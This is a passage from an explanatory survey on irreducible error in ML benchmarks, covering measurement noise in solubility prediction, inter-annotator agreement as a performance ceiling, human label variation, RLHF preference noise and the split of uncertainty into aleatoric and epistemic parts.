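The highest correlation a model can reach with a single measurement is the square root of the correlation between repeat measurements, because no model can predict the random error. If repeat measurements correlate at 0.81, the ceiling is 0.9. A correlation of 0.85 is therefore not suspicious, even though the model agrees with the measurements better than they agree with each other. If the test compares the model with the average of four measurements, the ceiling rises to 0.97.

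The other rule is about the size of errors. If two laboratories each make a random error with standard deviation σ, the variance of the difference between their values is σ² + σ² = 2σ². A difference with a standard deviation of 0.7 therefore means σ = 0.7/√2, or about 0.5. A perfect model still errs by that much when the test compares it with one laboratory's value. For any other model, the squares add up:

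(measured error)² = (model's own error)² + σ².

If the laboratories aren't equally careful, the split changes. With the same 0.7, a perfect model could show an error of almost 0.7 when scored against the less careful laboratory's measurements and almost none against the other's.

### Has solubility prediction reached its limit?

Solubility is how much of a substance dissolves in a given liquid. Chemists express it as a base-10 logarithm, log S, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten. In *Data-driven organic solubility prediction at the limit of aleatoric uncertainty*, Attia, Burns and colleagues (2025) trained two models to predict solubility, using a large database of published measurements, and tested them on molecules that weren't in the training data. Both models had a root mean square error (RMSE) of 0.83 on the SolProp test set. On the Leeds test set, their RMSEs were 0.95 and 0.99.

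Attia and colleagues estimated the limit by looking for identical solutions at the same temperature in different publications. They found 34, which involved only eight dissolved substances, and put the RMSE between laboratories at 0.75. They compared this directly with the models' 0.83 and concluded that the models were near the limit.

If 0.75 describes the difference between two laboratories' values, comparing it directly with a model's error skips the division by √2 that gives the error of a single measurement. A perfect model would then have an error of 0.53. The models' own error would be √(0.83² − 0.53²), or about 0.64, on SolProp and about 0.79 for the better model on Leeds, both larger than the experimenters' error. The SolProp error of 0.83 would be close to the lowest possible error only if 0.75 were already the error of a single measurement.

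Attia and colleagues also found that more training data stopped helping after about 5,000 data points on SolProp, and that the two models' predictions correlated more strongly with each other (0.81) than with the test data (about 0.65). Noisy test data would explain both results, but so would gaps or mistakes in the database on which both models trained.

Other estimates of the scatter are much lower. Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *SC3*, compared 481 pairs of substance and solvent with at least two independent sources each. The average disagreement was 0.106, and they argue that the usual figure of 0.6 to 0.8 describes the worst 5 to 10% of cases. Applying the √2 rule to the root mean square figures gives:

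| Estimate | Disagreement between sources (RMSE) | Error of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| Attia and colleagues, 34 solutions | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Ramani and colleagues, unreliable sources kept | 0.356 | 0.25 |
| Ramani and colleagues, unreliable sources removed | 0.182 | 0.13 |

The last row is probably too optimistic for other test sets, because Ramani and colleagues measured disagreement only after removing the sources that disagreed most. But even the estimate in the middle row is well below the error of the best of their 31 models, which was about 0.53 on their own benchmark.

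The lowest possible error in predicting solubility depends on the test set. *Pushing the limits of solubility prediction via quality-oriented data selection* (Sorkun, Koelman and Er, 2020) reports standard deviations between 0.27 and 0.72 in nine collections of data on solubility in water. It also describes a competition with a clean test set (standard deviation 0.17) and a noisy one (0.62). The 37 entries had an average error of 1.14 on the clean set, nearly seven times its standard deviation, and 1.62 on the noisy set. By the addition rule, the extra noise should have raised the error only from 1.14 to about 1.29, so the noisy set must also have contained harder molecules. *ADME prediction with KNIME*, which describes a model tested on the same competition's data, concludes that data quality is not the major limiting factor.

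#### Scatter or bias

The √2 rule assumes random errors, but Attia and colleagues write that experimental error in this field is "typically systematic rather than random". Chemists who think they are dissolving a pure, stable crystal may instead be dissolving a different crystal form, a solid that contains water, or one with no regular structure, and these dissolve differently. Two laboratories can then disagree because they measured different solids.

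Such an error is irreducible only for a model that sees nothing except the molecule, the solvent and the temperature. If the records included the crystal form, the model could use it. A laboratory that always reads high is easier still to correct, by estimating the offset and subtracting it. Suppose that differences between laboratories have a standard deviation of 0.7, and constant offsets alone account for 0.6 of it. Removing the offsets leaves √(0.7² − 0.6²) ≈ 0.36, and the lowest possible error drops from 0.5 to 0.25. Attia and colleagues cite a trial in which 12 laboratories used the same materials and collection methods, yet differences in data analysis alone produced standard deviations as high as 0.74. A shared method of analysis would presumably remove much of that variation.

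A direct way to test whether disagreement between laboratories limits a model's accuracy is to measure new solutions under one protocol. Nguyen, Shafaei and colleagues did this in *EnSol* (2026) for ten substances in ten solvents and got 78 usable values. If such disagreement had been holding back FASTSOLV, the model that Attia and colleagues released, its error should have fallen on these data, but it was 1.04. The new model, EnSol, had an error of 0.70, which is below the supposed limit of 0.75. This isn't decisive, because ten substances are few and some were unusual. On the Leeds set the two models were about level, at 0.94 for EnSol and 0.92 for FASTSOLV, and *DISSOLVR* (2026) lists 0.887 for FASTSOLV, so the lowest possible error on that set could still be near 0.9.

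Attia and colleagues were right that better test data would make progress easier to see, but they didn't show that their models had reached a limit. A large improvement would still be visible with noise of 0.53. If a model halved its own error from 0.64 to 0.32, its measured error would fall from 0.83 to 0.62. The high estimate of the scatter also affects how predictions are judged. *Data-Driven Critical Evaluation of the General Solubility Equation* uses a between-laboratory scatter of 0.5 to 1 to justify counting any prediction within a factor of ten as accurate.

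### When a model beats the floor

No model can beat the true floor on average, although one can by luck on a small test. If a model's error is below the estimated floor by more than luck can explain, something is wrong with the test or the estimate.

People usually attribute an error below the floor to contamination. The natural check is to test the model on new items from the same source. A contaminated model's error should jump above the floor on these items. The vision transformer's error rose on new photographs, but it stayed below the floor.

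The model may also share the errors in the labels. The estimators assume that label errors are random given the input, but on RVL-CDIP, the scanned-document test, they were not. Numerical data has the same problem when the training and test values come from the same laboratory, because the model can learn that laboratory's offset. Exposing these shared errors requires new labels or measurements from an independent process, since new items labelled in the same way wouldn't reveal them. The model's error should be higher against the independent values.

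The estimate can also be bad. Both CIFAR-10 estimates were, one because the synthetic images were a poor copy of the real ones and the other because the voters had a harder task than the original labellers. People also disagree for reasons other than randomness in the answer, such as not knowing it. Treating the PhD-level experts' answers on GPQA Diamond as soft labels could give an estimated lowest possible error as high as 35%, far above the error of the leading models.

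## What human disagreement shows about the limits of a test

Inter-annotator agreement, which is how often two people labelling the same item give the same label, gives some information about the highest possible score on a test. Many researchers assume that no model can score above it, but that assumption is usually wrong.

### What agreement implies about the ceiling

Suppose two people answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. A model that is right 97% of the time, with mistakes independent of theirs, agrees with either person on 0.97 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.1 = 87.6% of the questions. The model agrees with each person more often than they agree with each other because it makes fewer mistakes than they do.

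The ceiling depends on who wrote the answer key. If the key is one person's answers, a perfect model scores 90%. If the key is the majority vote of three such people, it is right when all three are right (72.9%) or exactly two are (24.3%). A perfect model then scores 97.2%, and the 97% model scores 94.4%. The 82% is the score one person would get with the other's answers as the key, not a ceiling for models.

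These numbers change if people make the same mistakes. In the middle column below, everyone is wrong on the same 5% of the questions, and each person's other mistakes are independent.

| | Independent mistakes | Half in common | All in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two people | 82% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Perfect model scored against one person | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Perfect model scored against the majority of three | 97.2% | 94.2% | 90% |

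When people make the same mistakes, each person is still right only 90% of the time, but they agree more often, and a majority vote corrects fewer mistakes. A model can also learn these shared mistakes and score higher than a perfect model, as models did on the scanned documents of RVL-CDIP. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports something similar for recordings of brain activity. Earlier studies had found that raters agree on 82 to 88% of recordings, but the paper found that this ceiling didn't apply to a dataset labelled by one team, because a model can learn that team's judgment.

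The rate at which annotators agree with each other can't be the ceiling on how often a model agrees with them, provided the annotators come from the same pool and answer independently. For a given question, let p be the share of people who would give the more common answer. Two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while a model that always gives the more common answer agrees with a random person with probability p. The difference is (1 − p)(2p − 1), which is never negative because p is at least one half. So the best possible model matches people at least as often as they match each other, and the two rates are equal only if every question is unanimous (p = 1) or evenly split (p = 1/2).

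Agreement of 82% could also come from a test with 64% unanimous questions and 36% evenly split ones. No model could match one person's answers more than 82% of the time on that test, so the common claim is true here. In general, if the agreement rate is A, the ceiling for matching one person lies between A and (1 + √(2A − 1))/2, which is 82% to 90% in this example. Finding the exact value requires several answers per question, as in the soft-label methods of the previous section. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) makes this kind of estimate for emotions.

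### From a limit on measurement to a limit on models

*Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs* (Gale, Church and Yarowsky, 1992) makes an early version of the claim. Word-sense disambiguation means choosing the meaning of a word in context, for example whether "sentence" means a punishment or a grammatical unit. The paper used agreement among human judges as an upper bound and described it as a limit on "our ability to measure performance". If judges disagree about a third of the cases, their labels can't show which of two good programs is better.

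Gale and colleagues first estimated the bound from an experiment by Julia Jorgensen, in which nine people sorted sentences by the meaning of a word. The agreement among them was only 68%. This is a strange limit for programs, because one that ignores the context and always picks a word's most common meaning gets 75% on ambiguous words. Gale and colleagues therefore changed the task. Five judges read 82 pairs of lines from an encyclopedia and decided whether a word had the same meaning in both. On average, a judge agreed with the majority 96.8% of the time. This isn't quite comparable with the 68%, because each judge's own vote counts towards the majority, and three of the five judges were Gale, Church and Yarowsky. But it shows that the bound depends on how the task is defined. When Gale and colleagues noted that programs for tagging parts of speech had come close to the 95% agreement among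 judges, they suggested refining the test.

Other studies treat agreement between annotators as a limit on model performance. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) is that agreement approximates an upper bound for a classifier. In *Rule Writing or Annotation*, a study of programs that find noun phrases, annotators scored between 83.9 and 92.9 against the official key. The study treats each annotator's score as the highest that a system trained on that annotator's labels could reach. Angluin and Laird's result on training noise contradicts this if the annotator's mistakes are random, though a system may well copy systematic mistakes.

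Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the claim that agreement between annotators limits how well a machine can score. They and a professional search service found several papers that stated it, but none that cited a source. They also found six papers with 20 systems that had scored above the agreement between annotators. The median agreement was 0.75 and the median score was 0.836. One system detected lies in court testimony. People do this only slightly better than chance, so they hardly agree about who is lying, but a program can still find better clues.

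These 20 systems refute the claim as a general rule, but Boguslav and Cohen were searching for counterexamples, so their number doesn't show how common such systems are. Some of the comparisons may also mix different scales. Researchers often report human agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, and a system's score as F1, which combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of true positives it finds. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, 82% agreement is a kappa of 0.64, so a model that matched people 70% of the time would seem to beat them. Boguslav and Cohen point out that the two measures coincide when chance agreement is close to zero, as when people mark phrases in a text. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) reviews which measure suits which task.

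*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) avoided such problems by simulating the annotators. Two simulated annotators answered "yes" with the same probability, which rose smoothly with a number x. Each labelled half of the 1,000 training items and all 100 test items. A simple model trained on the training labels had an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators' test labels, while the annotators had 0.58 against each other. When x was near the middle of its range, the annotators' answers were almost random, but the model always gave the more likely one.

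They then varied the simulation in 54 ways, and in 46 of them the model scored higher than the agreement between the annotators. In all eight exceptions, the annotators used information that the model didn't have, and in seven of those the model also chose its answers at random according to its probabilities. Differences between the annotators helped the model because, if one leaned towards "yes" and the other towards "no", it learned a compromise that was closer to each of them than they were to each other.

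Richie and colleagues suspect that the belief survived partly because most older models were too weak to reach the agreement rate, and partly because it makes models look better than they are. The belief can also waste money. They describe researchers who collected a new set of word-similarity judgments because models had reached the agreement rate on older sets, though the older sets might still have been useful for telling models apart.

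### Mistakes and different readings

People also disagree because some items have more than one reasonable reading, a kind of disagreement researchers call human label variation. In the Twitter study, annotators agreed with their own earlier labels more than with other people's in every dataset except one. This suggests that some of the disagreement came from lasting differences between people, not from carelessness.

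Much of the research on this uses natural language inference, a task in which people read two sentences and decide whether the first makes the second true, makes it false, or does neither. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and asked 50 people per pair to mark on a slider how likely the second sentence was to be true. After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with 39 answers each on average.

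If people disagreed only because of noise, the answers for a sentence pair should form one bell curve around the true value. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted a single bell curve to some of the answers, and also a mixture that could use several curves. They then checked which better predicted ten held-back answers. For most pairs the mixture had no advantage, but when the two differed, the mixture nearly always did better. On those pairs, people fall into groups, and the same groups appear among new answers. Collecting more ratings or changing the amount of context didn't make the disagreements go away. These results rule out random noise as the explanation for those pairs, but they don't show that every group has a reasonable reading, since a confusing "not" could mislead the same share of readers every time.

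Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, built a larger dataset, ChaosNLI, with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. To screen out careless workers, they mixed in items on which earlier annotators had nearly all agreed, and blocked people who got too many of these wrong. From two existing tests, SNLI and MNLI, they took only items on which three of the five original annotators had chosen the majority label. The new majority differed from the old key on 25% of these SNLI items and 32% of these MNLI items, which means it differed on at least 3.8% of the full SNLI set and 5.1% of the full MNLI set.

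Two of their items show the difference between a wrong answer key and real disagreement. In one, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the question is whether she is listening to music. The old answer was "true", but 93 of the 100 people chose "neither". In the other, someone is gliding under a huge parachute, and the question is whether this person is falling to safety. Fifty people chose "true" and 50 chose "neither". Changing the key fixes the first item, but any single answer to the second is arbitrary.

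Vote counts alone can't separate mistakes from reasonable minority readings, so *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) also collected explanations. Four annotators labelled 500 ChaosNLI items and explained each label in one sentence, producing 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same annotators judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without seeing who had written it. A label counts as an error if the annotators who gave it rejected all of their own explanations for it.

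In one item, people read that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents per piece for preprints, and judged whether preprints can cost as much as $5. In the first round, one person answered "true", one answered "false" and two answered "neither". The people who answered "true" and "false" later rejected their own explanations, so only "neither" was left.

By this definition, 37.6% of the items had at least one error. Removing the errors raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Keeping only the explanations that most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. Some rise was to be expected, since this procedure discards unpopular labels. But the items still had 1.50 labels on average after the first filter and 1.28 after the second, so mistakes explain only part of the disagreement.

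Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested how well vote counts find errors. They ranked labels by how few of the 100 ChaosNLI voters had chosen them, and 35 of the top 100 were errors. When they ranked labels by the other annotators' judgments of the explanations, 47 of the top 100 were errors, and GPT-4, which also read the explanations, found 46. A label's rarity is therefore weak evidence of a mistake, and the annotator's reason for choosing it is more useful. But the annotators saw everyone's explanations when they judged their own, so some may have withdrawn a reasonable reading because the others hadn't thought of it.

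### Four sources of variation

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a way to test whether a task has one shared truth. Their model has four sources of variation in labels:

- Some items are difficult for everyone.
- Some annotators have lasting tendencies, such as being strict or lacking expertise.
- The same person may answer differently when tired or distracted.
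- Some people consistently interpret items in the same way as each other and differently from the rest.

In the first three cases, people make errors in expressing an answer, whereas in the fourth, the answer itself differs from person to person. Chew and colleagues write the true label of item j for annotator i as μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where μⱼ is the shared reading and δᵢⱼ is how much that person's reading consistently differs from it. If every δᵢⱼ is zero, all annotators have the same true label for each item.

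To test whether people share one truth or have individual truths, one analysis of VariErr modelled the probability that a judge accepts a labeller's explanation. The log-odds of acceptance are a constant plus one term each for the item, the judge, the labeller and the labeller-judge pair. If there is one shared truth, the item terms should vary far more than the others, but if people have individual truths, the labeller and pair terms should vary far more than the item terms.

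| Source | Variance | Acceptance if this term is one standard deviation lower |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 | 76% |
| Item | 0.94 | 78% |
| Labeller–judge pair | 0.23 | 86% |
| Labeller | 0.02 | 89% |

The typical acceptance rate is about 90%. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better, but these numbers don't clearly support them. The labeller and pair variances add up to 0.25, about a quarter of the item variance, so the data don't meet their condition for individual truths. The data also don't meet the condition for one shared truth, because judges vary more than items. Chew and colleagues treat the differences between judges as evidence for individual truths, but a judge who accepts fewer explanations of every kind may just be stricter and interpret the sentences the same way as everyone else.

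Their other results depend on the definition of an error. When an error meant departing from the consensus label, items varied more than annotators (0.55 against 0.09). When it meant rejecting one's own earlier explanation, annotators varied a lot (1.41) and items hardly at all. Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of a departure from the consensus, but an item counted as ambiguous if the annotators had accepted more than one label for it, so the link follows partly from the definition. The evidence for tiredness and distraction is even weaker. Measuring them requires the same person to label the same item twice, but the two "trials" in the analysis are two ways of scoring one label.

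Chew and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one task and that two people may agree consistently because they share a bad habit. Their model is still useful as a list of what to measure. To separate the four sources, a test maker needs many annotators to label the same items, and some of them to label the items again later.

### One answer or a distribution of answers

One way to score contested items is to ask experts to agree on a single answer. This is the right choice for questions with a settled answer, such as those on GPQA Diamond, because disagreement about them comes from missing knowledge. It can also work for language tasks if the instructions are precise enough. The many withdrawn labels in VariErr are another reason to use this approach, since they show that raw human answers contain plain mistakes, and a model shouldn't get credit for predicting those.

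The other option is to compare the model's probabilities with the distribution of human answers, as Nie and colleagues recommend, and also Pavlick and Kwiatkowski. Natural language inference is usually defined by what a typical reader would infer. If readers are evenly divided, as with the parachute, a model that is certain of either answer is wrong about readers. But the distribution depends on who the readers are and how carefully they answer, so a test maker has to choose a population and remove careless answers first.

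The same score can mean different things under the two options. Suppose that people agree unanimously on 70% of the items and split 60–40 on the rest. A model scored against one random person's answers can get at most 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 88%, and the remaining 12% is irreducible. If experts have settled every item correctly, a model that scores 88% against their answers has made real mistakes on 12% of the items, and a better model could avoid them. If the target is the distribution of people's answers, a model could score 88% against one random person while being certain about every item, but its probabilities would be badly wrong on the split items.

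Nie and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large, a strong language model at the time, on ChaosNLI's contested MNLI items and compared it with a second panel of 100 people, who labelled a sample of 200 items.

| Score on the MNLI items | RoBERTa-large | Second panel of 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original key | 67.4% | 66% |
| Accuracy on the majority of the first 100 people | 63.5% | 86% |
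| Distance from the first 100 people's answers (0 is a perfect match) | 0.311 | 0.070 |

On the new key, the model is 22 points behind a large panel of people, far more than the small sample could explain. On the original key, it looks as good as the panel, so someone who saw only that result might conclude that it has reached the ceiling. By the last measure, the model was slightly worse than a program that ignores the sentences and gives each of the three answers the same probability. That program has a distance of 0.302.

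The human 86% is the agreement between two panels, so it isn't a ceiling either. If each item has only two plausible answers, the best possible score on the new key is between 86% and about 92%.

On SNLI and MNLI, the models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with the most human agreement to about 50% on those with the least. Nie and colleagues therefore doubt that trying to gain the last few points of accuracy on such tests is useful. They are right if people really disagree about the remaining items. If some of those items are mislabeled, correcting the labels would help more.

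### Preferences between AI answers

Companies train chat models partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer. Tests of reward models usually count one answer in each pair as correct. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists three assumptions behind RLHF: each person has a preference between the two answers, the comparison captures that preference, and combining the choices of people who disagree recovers the true signal.

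The first two assumptions are doubtful even for one person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If each choice has two options and people answer independently each time, the ceiling for predicting one such judgment is between 68% and 80%. A reward model that scored 70% could be at its ceiling or ten points below it. Because the sample is small, the 68% is also uncertain by about 11 points in either direction. The researchers responded by testing models only on pairs for which people had called one answer "much better". This raises the ceiling, but the score then doesn't measure how well models predict close calls.

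Trained annotators working on *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) kept finding pairs that were too ambiguous or subjective to choose between with confidence. One reason, according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), is that people weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety and politeness differently, while the model gets a single signal per pair.

When people disagree, a majority vote hides the minority view. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work in which majority voting under-represented some social groups, and warns that even methods that allow for diverse preferences can select one acceptable answer and drop the others. Keeping the individual votes avoids part of the problem. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts the votes in four public datasets, which have several annotators per comparison, into soft labels that preserve a 60–40 split in training.

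Some of the error in predicting preferences would disappear if the model knew which user was asking, just as knowing the customer's diet raised the best possible accuracy for predicting lunch orders. Some error would remain, because the same user may pick a different answer three days later for no reason the model could observe.

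## Splitting a model's uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts

Most benchmarks have only one answer per question, so the spread of people's answers can't show how low the error could go. Another approach splits the uncertainty in the model's own probabilities into a part that more knowledge would remove and a part that would remain. A reliable split would show, without extra labels, how much of the model's error is irreducible. But the common methods aren't reliable, and the better ones need extra labels.

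### The standard split

Let Y be the outcome and J the mechanism, meaning whatever the model doesn't know about how the outcome comes about. Given the training data, the total uncertainty about the outcome, measured as entropy in bits, is

H(Y) = H(Y|J) + I(J;Y).

This is the same split as for the reliability ceiling, but conditioned on the mechanism J instead of the input. Learning the mechanism would, on average, remove the epistemic part, the mutual information I(J;Y), and leave the aleatoric part, H(Y|J).

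Consider three coins. The first is fair. The second has either two heads or two tails. The third is bent so that it lands on one side 90% of the time, but nobody knows which side.

| Coin | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Lowest error once the mechanism is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 50% |
| Bent | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits | 10% |
| Two-faced | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 0% |

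For the first toss of any of these coins, the best prediction is heads with 50% probability, which is wrong half the time. The coins have very different error floors, but neither the probability nor the error rate shows this.

Nobody can list all the possible mechanisms behind a real benchmark, so researchers often use an ensemble, a set of models trained in the same way from different random starting points. Each model represents one guess about the mechanism. The average of the models' entropies estimates the aleatoric part. The entropy of their averaged prediction minus this average estimates the epistemic part, and it measures how much the models disagree. If one model gives heads a 90% probability and another gives it 10%, the results match the numbers for the bent coin, and if both give 50%, they match those for the fair coin.

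### What "irreducible" refers to

Researchers often use these words to mean different things. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper about language-model agents, lists seven schools of thought and shows that some contradict each other. One of its examples is equivalent to the two-faced coin. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the possible mechanisms, it is at its maximum, because one mechanism always gives heads and the other always gives tails. If it means the number of mechanisms still possible, it is close to its minimum, because only two of all the possible biases are left. If it means distance from the training data, it depends on what the model has seen.

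The dispute over aleatoric uncertainty matters more for error floors. Suppose a seed sprouts 10% of the time in a cold pot, 90% in a mild one and 10% in a hot one, and the three temperatures are evenly spaced and equally common. A model that can only fit a straight line to the probability fits a flat line at 36.7%. It predicts that no seed will sprout, and it is wrong 36.7% of the time no matter how much data it gets. A model that can fit a curve is wrong 10% of the time.

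Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever the best model of the chosen type can't remove, so they would count all of the straight-line model's error as irreducible. Others count only what no model could remove given the same inputs, which leaves 10%. A claim about an error floor needs the stricter definition, because the looser one gives only an upper limit on the floor.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had already argued in the journal *Structural Safety* in 2009 that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. Kirchhof and colleagues summarise their view as treating the two terms as labels that practitioners use to tell each other which uncertainties they intend to reduce. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) makes this more precise by defining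 epistemic uncertainty as what an available experiment could reduce. For a chatbot, asking the user a question is such an experiment. A vague request is then a source of epistemic uncertainty if the chatbot can ask what the user meant, and in effect of aleatoric uncertainty if it can't.

Still, not every limit is a matter of convention. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) notes that the word "aleatoric" covers both uncertainty that a richer model could remove, as with a die roll, and the true randomness of radioactive decay. For nearly all benchmarks, only the first kind is relevant.

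### Uncertainty that more of the same data can't remove

A common test for epistemic uncertainty is to add training data and see if the uncertainty falls. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case where this test fails. In everyday terms, a man has a fair coin in his left pocket and a coin with the same face on both sides in his right. The training data contains only tosses of the left coin, and the question is how the right coin will land.

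A million tosses of the left coin leave the uncertainty about the right coin at exactly one bit, because the two are unrelated. None of this uncertainty is aleatoric, since anyone who knew which two-faced coin it was could predict every toss. One toss of the right coin removes all of it. Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts:

- Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows the mechanism.
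- Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data from the same source.
- Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty shrinks only with data from a different source.

If the right coin is bent instead of two-faced, the epistemic part is 0.53 bits. Tossing the left coin never reduces it, but ten tosses of the right coin bring it below 0.01 bits on average. Including a small share of right-coin tosses in the training data helps only once the dataset is large enough to contain some. If they make up one in a million training examples, at least a quarter of the 0.53 bits remains until the dataset has about 780,000 examples.

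The example also shows that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. One defines it as the mutual information term, and the other as whatever uncertainty disappears as training data grows. All the uncertainty about the two-faced coin is epistemic under the first definition, but none of it is under the second, which would make it aleatoric even though the aleatoric term is zero.

An obvious objection is that nobody takes the second definition so literally, and that "reducible" only ever meant reducible by some data. Young replies that this concedes his point, because reducibility then depends on which data someone can collect. He adds that researchers build the literal definition into their tools, for instance when they validate an estimator by showing that its epistemic uncertainty falls as the dataset grows. The objection is a fair defence of the word, but it doesn't justify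 concluding that an error must be irreducible because more data stopped helping, as with the solubility models.

New information can also move uncertainty from one part to the other. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin and cover it, and we treat the first coin as the unknown mechanism and the second as the outcome to predict. Seeing the first coin wouldn't help predict the second, so the one bit of uncertainty about the second is all aleatoric. If we then learn that the coins match, seeing the first would reveal the second, so that bit becomes epistemic.

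### Why ensembles disagree too little or too much

Ensemble disagreement can overestimate or underestimate epistemic uncertainty. Young proves that disagreement falls to zero when training leads every member to the same best prediction, even if the epistemic uncertainty is large. In his experiment, eight small neural networks learned to predict the bent coin when given no tosses of it. Their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits after 3,000 times as much training, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.53 bits. By the end they had all learned to answer 50%, the right answer for someone who doesn't know which way the coin is bent.

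The opposite error occurs when many solutions fit the data and each member's solution still depends partly on its random starting point. Young trained 60-parameter linear models on 20 examples. The variance of their predictions matched, with a median error of 1.9%, a formula in which variance is proportional to the square of the scale of the starting values. Doubling that scale quadruples the variance, although the data and the true uncertainty stay the same. The estimate was right only when the scale happened to match the true spread of the quantity the models were learning.

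These are small, artificial cases at two extremes, and real ensembles fall somewhere in between. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) note in *JUCAL* that batch size, learning rate and other settings all affect how much an ensemble disagrees, and that developers usually choose these settings without considering disagreement. They tune two constants on held-out labelled data, one for the members' own uncertainty and one for the disagreement between them. This lowered the log-loss on text classification by up to 15%. This tuning can't help with the coin in the right pocket, because held-out tosses of the left coin don't show how much the members should disagree about the right one.

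### Predicting two answers at once

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to separate a model's reducible uncertainty from its irreducible uncertainty by training the model to predict two independent answers to the same question instead of one.

| Coin | Heads on one toss | Heads on both of two tosses | Heads on the second toss after heads on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
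| Fair | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Bent | 50% | 41% | 82% |
| Two-faced | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Johnson and colleagues compare this to a student who peeks at someone else's answer, which doesn't help if the student already knows the material. Likewise, seeing one toss doesn't change the prediction for a fair coin, because there was nothing left to learn about the coin. The toss does change the prediction for the other two.

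The size of the change shows how far the model's probability is from the true one. If p is the probability of heads on one toss and q is the probability of heads on the second toss after heads on the first, the average squared gap between p and the true probability is p(q − p). For the bent coin, this is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, so the gap is 0.4, which matches the coin's true probability of either 0.9 or 0.1. The gap is 0 for the fair coin and 0.5 for the two-faced coin.

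This works only if the model is calibrated for pairs. Among all the coins for which it predicts a 41% chance of two heads, two heads must come up 41% of the time, and the same must hold for every other pair of outcomes. Calibration for single tosses isn't enough, because a model that answers 50% for every coin in an even mix of heads-only and tails-only coins is calibrated for single tosses. Training on pairs with the ordinary log-loss pushes a model towards pair calibration, but reaching it requires enough data and a large enough model. The two answers must also be independent, so the annotators can't consult each other.

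Suppose the condition holds, and the model gives 50% for some coins and estimates the squared gap at no more than 0.0005. Then at least 95% of those coins must have a true probability between 40% and 60%.

The method also detects when a model is too simple. In the seed example, every member of an ensemble of straight-line models converges to 36.7%, so the members agree and the ensemble classifies all its uncertainty as aleatoric. But two seeds in the same pot both sprout 27.7% of the time, far more often than the 13.4% expected if 36.7% were right for every pot. A model trained on pairs of seeds could learn this higher rate even if it couldn't learn how temperature affects sprouting.

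Johnson and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with about 50 human labels each. They compared each method's estimate of the squared gap with the actual squared gap, measured against the human votes. They then made the task harder by adding categories and scrambling the middle of each picture.

| Method | Original task: estimated gap | Original task: actual gap | Harder task: estimated gap | Harder task: actual gap |
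|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Best network trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The error in the ensemble's probabilities nearly tripled, but its estimate of that error didn't change. The network trained on pairs had the advantage of estimating its own error accurately both times, although the best network wasn't much better than the ensemble at predicting the votes themselves.

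Splitting uncertainty is harder for longer outputs. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to make true statements about the digits of pi, such as that a certain digit is even. The estimates usually matched the theory, but for some badly formed statements they were off by a factor of 10,000 or more. The number of possible pairs of sentences is enormous, so it is hard to calibrate a model over all of them.

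Two answers per question don't determine the lowest possible error exactly, either. Two tosses of the bent coin agree 82% of the time, and that rate alone is compatible with an error floor anywhere from 10% to 18%, just as it is for two annotators. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the method to any number of answers per question, and the check comes closer to the full distribution of true probabilities as that number grows.

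### How well the common estimates work in practice

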